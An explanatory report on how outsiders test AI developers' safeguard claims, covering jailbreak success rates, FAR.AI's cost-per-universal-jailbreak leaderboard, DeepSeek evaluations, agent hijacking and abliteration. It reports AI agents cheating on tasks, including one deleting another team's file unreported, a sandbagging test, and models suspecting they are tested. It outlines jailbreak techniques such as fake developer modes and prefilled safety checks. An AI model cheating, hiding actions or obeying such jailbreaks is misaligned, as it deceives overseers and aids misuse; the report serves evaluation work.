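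Comparisons between the two companies' models are less reliable. OpenAI tested whether a user could talk Claude out of its instructions, using prompts that people had found by attacking OpenAI's own models. This gave Claude an advantage because nobody had searched for its particular weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledged this and warned against drawing sweeping conclusions from the exercise.

A newer project, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, compares many more models. The AI security startup launched it on 1 December 2026, and one of its tests measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, across 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space on a shared system. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

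The models' cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%.

The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance, but the order of the better models is less certain. The interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, but repeats tend to give similar results, so they add less information than new scenarios would. The ranking also depends on the hazard. For example, Google's newest models were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

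Gray Swan's figures are hard to compare with developers' claims. Anthropic, for example, described the level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 as "low", which is too vague for any cheating rate to clearly contradict. If developers published a rate for a described set of tasks, outsiders could test it.

Outsiders also cannot fully rerun Gray Swan's tests. The company keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data, which would make later scores meaningless. The precaution is sensible, but readers then have to trust Gray Swan instead of the developer. Gray Swan says it pays for the public evaluations itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

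### Results that public access cannot reproduce

Secret questions also make it hard to check a developer's internal tests. An outsider can write similar questions, but if the scores differ, the new questions may just be harder or easier. An outsider also can't use the API to verify that a bug bounty lasted 1,000 hours.

Trials with human participants are difficult to repeat for a different reason. Anyone can recruit volunteers and give them access to a public model. A university might be able to repeat Anthropic's crop-disease exercise, but on the public version of Fable 5 some of the teams' requests could go to a weaker model. The university would then be measuring how much the product helps people, whereas Anthropic's judgement was about the underlying model.

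The same obstacle rules out most reruns of dangerous-capability tests on models that are not open-weight. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI tested OpenAI's models, with their safeguards against hacking switched off, on a simulated company network. It warned that the results do not reflect how the models perform for the public. A customer's lower score on a similar exercise would not have contradicted AISI's results, because the safeguards might account for the whole difference.

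Ordinary customers may also see less of a model's reasoning than invited testers do. OpenAI describes a test by Apollo Research, a group that looks for deception in AI models, which checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead to restrictions on it. The model answered correctly, which was reassuring. But OpenAI had also let Apollo read the reasoning, and 52% of the samples showed at least moderate signs that the model suspected its behaviour was being tested, which Apollo could not have learned from the answers alone.

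Testers can lose their accounts for running some tests that public access allows. Agarwal sent OpenAI's models questions from a benchmark of hazardous biology knowledge, and OpenAI later revoked Agarwal's API key for prohibited biological use. Agarwal found no sign that the revocation had affected the results, but a tester who lost access halfway through could not have finished.

A safeguard can also hide a fault in the model it protects. OpenAI gave the biosecurity organisation SecureBio several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra three weeks before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether the model would help someone evade companies' screening of synthetic DNA orders. With the safety classifiers switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of the requests, although earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported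 this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. Every version with the full safeguards also refused every request, so a customer running the same test would have seen the same result whether or not OpenAI had fixed the model.

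## What a jailbreak after launch shows about a safeguard claim

Most outside tests that make the news soon after a launch are jailbreaks, and journalists report that the new model's safeguards are broken. Whether the developer's claim was false depends on its wording.

Developers rarely claim that nobody can get past their safeguards, a claim that a single jailbreak would disprove. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. Developers more often claim that their safeguards are hard to get past, or that nobody has found a universal jailbreak yet, and a single jailbreak is weak evidence against either claim.

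| Claim | What would refute it | What one narrow jailbreak adds |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can get past the safeguards | Any success | It refutes the claim |
| The model refused every request in a described test | A different result when someone reruns that test | Nothing, unless it comes from the same test |
| Nobody has found a universal jailbreak | A universal jailbreak that someone had already found | Nothing |
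| Getting past the safeguards takes experts several days | Success with much less work | Little, unless the tester recorded the work |
| The safeguards are stronger than the previous model's | The same attacks working at least as well on the new model | Nothing, without a test of the old model |

The third claim is about what people knew on a certain date, so a universal jailbreak found a week later would not make it false, though the discovery might disappoint customers who had taken the claim as a forecast. Suppose testers work for 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and each hour has the same small chance of success. Dividing three by the number of trials is a shortcut for estimating how high the true rate could still be, which here is three per 1,000 hours, or one every 333 hours. After launch, a thousand people spending 20 minutes each on the model would put in about 333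 hours in an evening.

### Grok 4 and GPT-5

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and within two days the security company NeuralTrust reported that it had jailbroken the model. xAI had not yet published a system card for Grok 4. The jailbreak was evidence of weak safeguards, but there was no detailed claim for it to refute.

OpenAI released GPT-5 the following month and reported 5,000 hours of red-teaming. Within a day, several groups, including the security companies NeuralTrust and SPLX, said they had got past its safeguards. The contrast is less damning than it looks because it compares hours of work with time on the calendar. If 2,500 people each spent two hours attacking GPT-5 on its first day, they matched OpenAI's 5,000 hours.

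The subject matter also differed. OpenAI cited the 5,000 hours when describing GPT-5's safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, while NeuralTrust's example was a firebomb. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, jailbreaks are often much easier to find outside biological misuse, which is among the most heavily defended areas. FAR.AI, which tested GPT-5 with OpenAI, reported in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that the new safeguards protected better than o3's against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. So GPT-5 could be jailbroken on its first day and still have better safeguards than o3 in the area where OpenAI had made its strongest claims.

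NeuralTrust and SPLX both sell products for protecting AI systems, and alarming results help them sell those products. This probably affects which transcripts they publish, though it doesn't make the transcripts false. A company that tries 50 requests and gets one harmful answer may publish only that one. Unless it also reports the number of attempts, readers can't tell whether the safeguard fails half the time or very rarely.

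### Whether the answer is any good

A model can comply with a dangerous request and still give a wrong or useless answer. In *The jailbreak tax* (2025), Nikolić and colleagues measured this effect without using dangerous questions. They trained models to refuse harmless questions, such as maths problems, and then jailbroke the models. Because they knew the right answers, they could tell how much the jailbreaks reduced accuracy. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 92%.

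Counting on this loss as a safeguard would be risky. *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report for FAR.AI by Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), cites newer work by Daniel Zhu and colleagues, who found that the loss disappears as models become more capable. AISI likewise found that the forbidden information its universal jailbreaks extracted was about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would give.

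Most published jailbreak results don't measure whether the model's answers were accurate. The staff who checked FAR.AI's automated graders were experts in attacking models, not in chemistry or biology. They checked whether answers were specific enough for a specialist to judge, but not whether they were right. AISI warns that, in one of its own comparisons, the rate at which a model complies doesn't show whether a novice could use what it wrote. A jailbreak whose answers haven't been checked in these ways is good evidence that a safeguard failed, but much weaker evidence that anyone is in more danger.

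### How often attacks succeed

The attack success rate accounts for the number of attempts, which a screenshot omits. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) uses this rate to compare three Anthropic models. Franco, who heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in June 2026 and later added Fable 5.1.

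The test set had 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, from hate speech to malware. Another AI model attacked all three models with single-step attacks, which get one try at a request, and adaptive attacks, which adjust to the model's replies. Whenever an initial grader marked an answer as harmful, a panel of five models from different companies reviewed it, and Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four agreed.

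| Attack success rate | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive attacks | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Single-step attacks | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Both types together | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
| Adaptive, counting only attempts that got a reply | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Single-step, counting only attempts that got a reply | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

The last two rows show that Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 against adaptive attacks came mostly from replying less often. Fable 5 replied to only 56% of the attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. When it did reply, adaptive attacks worked almost as often as they did on the older model. Its advantage against single-step attacks held whether measured across all attempts or only those that got a reply.

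Not answering does protect against misuse, so the first three rows still matter. But a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything, and nobody would buy it. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published on 1 December, introduced an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. A developer's report of a low attack success rate is incomplete if it doesn't say how many ordinary requests the model refuses.

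The rate also depends on how many judges must agree. If Franco had accepted the vote of any one judge, Fable 5's combined rate would have been 4.5%, and if all five had needed to agree, it would have been 0.8%. Fable 5 did best under every rule. Opus 4.8 did worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes were enough, but better under any stricter rule. Reading only the start of each answer would also have caused mistakes, because about a fifth of the confirmed jailbreaks began with something like a refusal and then gave the harmful content.

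Franco confirmed a total of 620 harmful answers from Fable 5, some of them from attacks that were never tried on Fable 5.1, and concluded that even the best-tested models "remain reliably breakable". Anthropic had claimed only that its bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak. The 620 answers do not establish a universal jailbreak, because Franco counted successes one request at a time, but they would refute a claim that Fable 5 cannot be jailbroken.

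The study mostly supports Anthropic on hacking, where the company had made its most specific claims. Anthropic's unnamed outside partner had tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and all of them failed. Franco also tried fixed, well-known techniques. In the cybersecurity category, they produced no confirmed jailbreaks of Fable 5 in roughly 4,400 attempts, and 21 of Opus 4.8. The two stronger types of attack together succeeded 0.3% of the time on Fable 5 and 9.2% on Opus 4.8. Franco's requests were different from the partner's, so this is not a replication, but it is independent evidence that supports the same conclusion.

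Fable 5 was weakest in another category, requests for misinformation, where the two stronger types of attack succeeded 21.7% of the time. An average over ten categories can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is on the dangers a developer made claims about.

The Fable 5.1 results suggest that a safeguard claim about one version may not hold for the next, even when the version number barely changes. Single-step attacks succeeded 0.4% of the time on Fable 5 and 7.6% on Fable 5.1. Some of that rise may come from the attacker, because Franco used a newer attacking model to test Fable 5.1 and did not rerun Fable 5 against it. But a better attacker cannot easily explain why adaptive attacks on child-safety requests worked about half as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5.

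### How much work a jailbreak takes

A claim that safeguards are hard to get past is about effort, so the most direct way to test it is to time an expert trying. AISI did this for two unnamed leading models released six months apart. Its red-teamers looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in each. Finding one took about 10 minutes for the first model, because a publicly known weakness still worked, and more than seven hours for the second, because the expert had to develop a new attack.

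Both models were jailbroken, and AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system covered by the report. Recording only whether a model could be jailbroken would have shown no progress, even though the work required had increased about fortyfold.

Luck affects how long a search takes, and AISI gives only one time for each model. If the two models were equally robust and every minute of work had the same chance of success, the second search would still take at least 40 times as long as the first about 2% of the time (1/41). Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, particularly as only one of the searches needed a new attack.

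The time an expert needs to break a safeguard is easy to compare with a standard, such as the several days that Anthropic set for Fable 5. A safeguard broken in seven hours would not meet that standard. But the time depends on who the expert is and what they already know, so another team could not easily reproduce the seven-hour result. Once somebody has found an attack, the next person may need only minutes to use it. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its own staff to develop an attack.

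### FAR.AI's price for a jailbreak

FAR.AI tried to make the effort of jailbreaking different models easier to compare by automating the search for jailbreaks and measuring the effort in dollars. Its launch post of 29 July, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), ranks four leading models by how much an attacker using FAR.AI's software would have to spend to find one universal jailbreak.

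Timm and colleagues assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500. The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Running every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers tested in three stages. A combination first had to work on half of a sample of 8 requests in a domain, then on half of 24 new ones. If it passed both stages, they ran it on all 72 requests in that domain and called it universal if it worked on at least three-quarters of them.

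| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5 in at least one domain. For hacking alone, the estimated cost for Grok 4.5 was $24. The dollar figures come from the random search, so a skilled attacker would probably pay less.

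These figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are not market prices. They also depend partly on what each developer charges for its API, which makes an expensive model look a little more robust than a cheap one with identical safeguards. But API prices could not plausibly differ enough to explain a gap of more than two hundredfold.

Timm and colleagues measured the models against their own minimum standard, which requires defences that other developers already use. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell well short of it. That is strong evidence of weak safeguards, but determining whether xAI or Google had made a false claim would mean comparing the results with what each company had published.

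The leaderboard also shows that a new model's safeguards can improve in one domain while staying about the same or weakening in others. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology against the older Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. xAI could truthfully have advertised stronger biological safeguards even though Grok had not become safer overall.

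### Why "none found" is a floor

The leaderboard supports Anthropic's claim about Fable 5. On 30 June, Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for the model. In mid-July, FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations that had not been designed for any one model and found no universal jailbreak either. Many of these combinations worked on two competing models, which makes the Fable 5 result much more convincing than if the test had never exposed a weak safeguard.

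But the $14,000 is a statistical lower limit. An attacker searching in the same way would probably have to spend at least that much, and there may be no jailbreak to find. If FAR.AI kept testing without finding one, the limit would rise even though the model had stayed the same.

The number of combinations tested sets a similar limit. When none of 1,000 randomly drawn combinations works, the share of all combinations that work is probably below 0.3%. Timm and colleagues count more than 100 million possible combinations, so as many as 300,000 working ones could exist, many of them near-copies of each other.

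The graders also overlooked 23.6% of successful jailbreaks in a check against human judgement, while wrongly counting only 2.3% of failed ones as successes. They missed a third of the successes in biology and 11% in hacking. If the biology misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and fall short of the three-quarters threshold. They can't have been spread quite that evenly, because ten biology jailbreaks were found against Grok 4.3. Still, finding no jailbreaks is weaker evidence in biology than in hacking.

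The largest gap is in the type of attack. FAR.AI left out methods that adjust to the model's replies, planning to add them later, but those methods worked best on Fable 5 in Franco's study. The gap is even clearer for Opus 4.8. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks for it, while Franco recorded 1,315 harmful answers. These results are compatible because Timm and colleagues looked for a reusable jailbreak, while Franco counted every individual success. A developer could therefore accurately cite the first result and a critic the second.

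Developers have released newer models since July, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. Gray Swan reports that a single jailbreak attempt to get help with chemical weapons succeeds 1.4% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time on Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rate on Gemini 4 Neon is 6.2%. Both models usually resist a single attempt, but attackers can try again. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success on chemical weapons after about 12 tries with Gemini 4 Neon and about 49 with GPT-6.2 Astra. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer may ban the account first, so these numbers are only rough guides.

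### How serious a jailbreak is

Jailbreak headlines like those of 2025 appeared again in June, when the security blog Schneier on Security published *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026). Anthropic did not deny that people had got past the safeguards, but it called every jailbreak reported so far minor.

Anthropic based this on what it calls a safety margin. It had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many hacking-related requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would slip through. A jailbreak that works only on requests inside this margin bypasses the classifier without giving the user anything Anthropic considers dangerous. Anthropic classed the bypass that Amazon reported as this kind of jailbreak.

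The argument is reasonable, since a cautious filter will always block some harmless requests. But if the developer decides after each report where the margin ends, it can call almost any jailbreak minor. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, by FAR.AI head Gleave and others, complains that developers listen to reports but contest their severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

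An agreed scale would leave less room for this. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed four criteria, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
- **Breadth** is how many different offensive tasks the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little skill and effort an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
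- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

In a more detailed draft, Anthropic combined the four scores into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors may raise the calculated level if they think it is too low, for instance because the developer has no quick fix, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 without further scoring, however broad or easy it is.

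The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on the date. The draft gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then, when no other tool could find the flaw. The same output today would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. A jailbreak can therefore become less severe without any improvement in the safeguards, because other models and tools gain the same capability.

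For that reason, a jailbreak's severity doesn't show whether a safeguard claim was true. If a developer says its model never writes code to exploit software flaws, and an outsider gets it to write an exploit that any rival model would also write, the claim is false even though the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The scale is more useful for deciding how quickly to respond, or whether a government should respond.

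Outsiders can check some of the scores. They can estimate capability gain by sending the same task to other public models and comparing the answers. Discoverability is harder to check because publishing a technique raises its score. A technique scores zero if it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted tester keeps it confidential. The scale therefore rewards private reporting, which is safer but leaves the public relying on the developer's description of what the tester found.

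The draft also covers only hacking, so it offers no rating for jailbreaks in the other four domains that FAR.AI tested. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed another rating system, modelled on the one security teams use for ordinary software flaws. The system grades a jailbreak by the capability it adds, its scope and how easily an attacker could deploy it (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The Forum's members are AI developers, so the companies whose safeguards outsiders are testing would also have written the scale for judging the failures.

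## Outside tests of open-weight models, from DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3

Outsiders who find a problem with an open-weight model after its release can show that a safety claim was wrong and warn companies that planned to build on it, but they can't stop people who already have the model from using it.

Outside testers examined DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, within weeks of its release in January 2025. They found that it would give harmful help on almost any subject when attacked. DeepSeek later reported that R1 was about as safe as other leading models. Most of the numbers behind the two accounts agree, even though the accounts sound incompatible.

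### Cisco's jailbreak test of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 without publishing a safety evaluation, so the first testers had no claim to check and compared the model with its rivals instead. Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems, and the University of Pennsylvania ran one of the most widely reported tests.

The researchers used HarmBench, a public collection of requests for harmful help. According to *SoK* (2025), a security comparison of GPT and DeepSeek models, HarmBench has 510 requests, of which 400 are text only. They cover subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation and chemical weapons, and some ask for copyrighted text. The researchers picked 50 of the 400 at random and used a program to search for a jailbreak for each one. They set R1's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero to make the results easier to reproduce. Software checked whether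 R1 had refused, and people reviewed the jailbreaks.

The program found a working jailbreak for each of the 50 requests, and the assessment cost less than $50. With 95% confidence, the program would succeed on at least 94% of HarmBench's text requests.

Several other models also did badly. Futurism's *DeepSeek failed every security test* put the attack success rate at 96% for Meta's Llama 3.1, also open-weight, and a reader commenting under Cisco's post cited 86% for GPT-4o. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gave 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26% for OpenAI's o1. The gap between R1 and o1 is far too large to be chance, but R1 and Llama differ by only two requests. If those two models were equally weak, both of the program's failures would be on Llama about a quarter of the time.

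Some accounts of Cisco's test of R1 left out the jailbreaks. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) summarised it as 50 harmful prompts, of which R1 blocked none. A reader could easily conclude that R1 answered any dangerous question asked plainly, but Cisco did not find that. In tests described in the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), about 30% of 120 plain harmful requests to R1-0528, a May 2025 update, succeeded.

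### CAISI's evaluation of September 2025

CAISI published a much broader evaluation on 30 September 2025, which its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), summarized in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI used 19 benchmarks to compare R1, R1-0528 and the newer DeepSeek V3.1 with four American models: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

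*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reported that CAISI ran the models' weights locally instead of using the developers' APIs. This can be true only of the DeepSeek models and gpt-oss, because outsiders cannot download the weights of the other three models.

Under a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. NIST describes R1-0528 as DeepSeek's most secure model, so the original R1 presumably did no better.

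CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent do something its user didn't ask for. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow such instructions. In a simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login details. In one of the underlying results, reported by Ticong, R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models.

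The 94% depends heavily on the attack that CAISI chose. The *FlagEval* testers tried 96 jailbreak requests on the same version of R1 and succeeded 39.6% of the time. R1 has no single true failure rate, because any figure depends on which attacks are used and how the results are graded. But the higher figure is more relevant for judging what a determined attacker could do, because an attacker will use whichever technique works best.

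### What DeepSeek reported about R1

In a safety report at the back of its research paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek concluded that R1's safety was comparable to that of other frontier models. Most of the evidence is about R1 as it ran on DeepSeek's online service, with a filter that people who download the model do not get.

The filter has two stages. After each exchange, software compares the user's request with a list of keywords that often appear in risky conversations. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to another model, DeepSeek-V3, along with eleven safety rules. The system then uses V3's verdict to decide whether to retract the answer.

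DeepSeek tested R1 with and without a filter and compared it with other models on six public safety benchmarks, where higher scores mean safer behaviour. With the filter, R1 scored 89.3 on HarmBench and averaged 95.0 overall, slightly above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average of 94.6. Without it, R1 scored 35.0 on HarmBench and averaged 85.9, the lowest average in the comparison.

The unfiltered average, still fairly high at 85.9, conceals most of the difference that filtering makes. DeepSeek gave a separate unfiltered score only for HarmBench and used the same scores for the other five benchmarks in both averages, so a 54-point drop on HarmBench lowered the average by only 9 points. One of the other five, BBQ, measures social bias rather than whether a model helps people do harm.

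DeepSeek attributed R1's weakness on HarmBench to questions about intellectual property. For example, R1 wrote out the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World" when asked, instead of refusing. DeepSeek must have been explaining the unfiltered model's weakness, since R1 with the filter scored higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1.

Song lyrics cannot account for most of R1's low score of 35. Only 100 of HarmBench's 400 text requests concern copyright, so if R1 had failed all of those and handled everything else safely, it would have scored 75. Even if DeepSeek had left out the 100 requests that come with a background passage, which would give copyright more weight, R1 would have scored 67.

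R1's chain of thought accounted for part of the rest. With this reasoning hidden, the unfiltered score rose to 58.0, so in many cases the harmful material was apparently in the reasoning and not in the final answer. This is somewhat reassuring for a company that shows its customers only the answers, but it doesn't reduce the risk of misuse by people who run the model themselves, because they can read everything it writes.

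### DeepSeek's own jailbreak results

For the jailbreak test in its report, DeepSeek wrote 20 questions on each of 28 topics in Chinese and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120 questions across both languages. It then randomly combined questions with phrases from a collection of 2,232 jailbreak templates. GPT-4o classified each response as safe, unsafe or a refusal. The table gives the share it classified as unsafe.

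| Model | Plain questions | Questions with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 without the filter | 25.2% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with the filter | 8.5% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 without the filter | 17.6% | 36.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with the filter | 5.3% | 2.3% |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.8% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 30.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 26.2% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 12.1% |

(The 85.9% here is a share of unsafe answers. It is a coincidence that R1's unfiltered benchmark average was also 85.9, on a scale where higher is better.)

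Both accounts can be true on these figures. Cisco found jailbreaks for all 50 of its requests, CAISI got answers to 94%, and DeepSeek got unsafe answers to 86% when it switched the filter off. The three used different attacks and questions, but their results for the downloadable model broadly agree. DeepSeek's claim that R1 is comparable to its rivals holds for the online service. It also roughly holds for the downloadable model when users ask plain questions, since R1's 25.2% is not much worse than GPT-4o's 22.0%.

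Comparing one service with another was reasonable because DeepSeek could not switch off the filters on Claude or o1, and testing R1 without its own filter would have put it at a disadvantage. But many users never use DeepSeek's service, and a company that downloads R1 to build a product gets the model without the filter, shown in the first row of the table. DeepSeek advised such companies to add a similar filter, but someone who wants to misuse R1 will ignore that advice.

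DeepSeek's summary does not always distinguish R1's results with the filter from its results without it. For example, it praises R1 as exceptionally good at handling requests about illegal and criminal behaviour. R1 gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of those requests with the filter, its best result in the four categories, but to 28.9% without it, its second-worst.

The filter's success against jailbreaks also calls for caution. The jailbroken questions produced fewer unsafe answers than the plain ones because the filter blocked so many of them. Together, R1 and the filter rejected 87.3% of the jailbroken questions. Jailbreak templates tend to contain conspicuous phrases, which probably made them easy to catch. Nobody had designed these templates to get past the keyword list, and an attacker who did might succeed much more often than 4.3% of the time.

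### Why R1 was so easy to jailbreak

DeepSeek says open-weight models are more vulnerable to jailbreaks because copies that people run themselves have no filter. That explains why R1 did worse than the online service, but not why it did so much worse than other open-weight models. Without a filter, V3 gave unsafe answers to 36.4% of the jailbroken questions and Qwen2.5 to 29.7%, about the same as GPT-4o.

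Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's low-cost training methods, including the reinforcement learning that taught R1 to reason, might have damaged the model's safety. DeepSeek's data partly support this. R1 and V3 started from the same base model, so the large difference in safety between them must come from what DeepSeek did afterwards. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an academic study, also found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than V3. But Llama 3.1, which is not a reasoning model, did almost as badly as R1 in Cisco's test, so a model can have weak safeguards without being trained to reason.

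DeepSeek may simply have done less safety training than its rivals. It used 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, but in the last stage of reinforcement learning it added the rewards for helpful and harmless answers only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps. DeepSeek found that running this part for longer could teach the model to game the reward. The same academic study also found that R1's strong reasoning and weak safeguards let it write jailbreaks that worked on itself and on smaller models from Google and Meta.

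### CAISI's political mandate

CAISI evaluated DeepSeek partly because President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, responded to the evaluation by saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) included a reaction that presented the evaluation as confirming long-standing warnings about Chinese models.

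A mandate like this can influence which models CAISI tests, what it tests them for and how officials describe the results. CAISI also compared the models' prices and counted how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, neither of which has much to do with whether a model helps people cause harm. But politics probably doesn't explain the jailbreak figure, because DeepSeek had the opposite interest and its own figure was 85.9%.

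The comparison with American models is less reliable. GPT-5 and Opus 4 run only on servers where their developers can add filters. If those filters were on, the test compared a model without filters (94%) to models with them (8%). The fairest comparison would be with gpt-oss, which anyone can download, but NIST's summary combines the American models into one figure.

### What open weights change

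Anyone can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission. Testers can run a fixed copy, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4, so the developer can't change the model during a test. They can also examine the model's internal activity as well as its answers. Outsiders can also improve a model. Ticong reports that Huawei and Zhejiang University produced DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a version that Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats.

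The same freedom lets people remove safeguards. In a method called abliteration, they find the pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals and edit the parameters to suppress it. They can also train the model a little further on examples of compliance. In April 2026, independent researchers reported that they had cut refusals by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 from 100% to 5%. This took about ten hours and cost less than $500, whereas FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by random search would cost $14,000 or more.

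In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) argued that guardrails were easy to remove from R1 and also from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, which are closed models that customers could train further. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can screen the training data that customers submit, or close the service, but DeepSeek has no such control over a downloaded copy of R1.

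For an open-weight model, even an accurate claim that the model refuses dangerous requests gives little reassurance about skilled attackers. What the model could do if it never refused matters more. A claim about safeguards could still be useful if the developer reported how much work it takes to remove them. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) recommends testing how well a model resists abliteration before releasing its weights. It also recommends placing obligations on companies that host open-weight models for others. These companies could add filters even though the developer no longer can.

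Ordinary safeguards still have some value, because many people who might misuse a model won't spend ten hours modifying it. Tests of resistance to hijacking are as informative for an open-weight model as for a closed one, because the victim of a hijacked agent is usually its own user, who has no reason to remove the protection.

### An old jailbreak and DeepSeek V4

By 2026, DeepSeek's models had become much better at refusing direct requests. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) reported in *Security Stress Test* that, in FAR.AI's tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused every direct request about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

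Three simple attacks then got past the safeguards 98–100% of the time in every domain. The first, a prompt pretending that the model was in a developer's test mode with no restrictions, took about 15 minutes and worked on every request. Someone had published this jailbreak on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek V3.2, and FAR.AI used it unchanged.

The second attack took about 45 minutes to develop and relied on an invented user with special authorisation. The third took about two and a half hours and used a feature that lets customers write the start of the model's answer. The testers inserted a fake safety check there, so that V4-Pro appeared to have already judged the request safe. Each of these two attacks succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the attacks did not make its answers useless.

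A developer that reported only the results for plain requests could have truthfully claimed a 100% refusal rate, and anyone who reran that test would have confirmed it.

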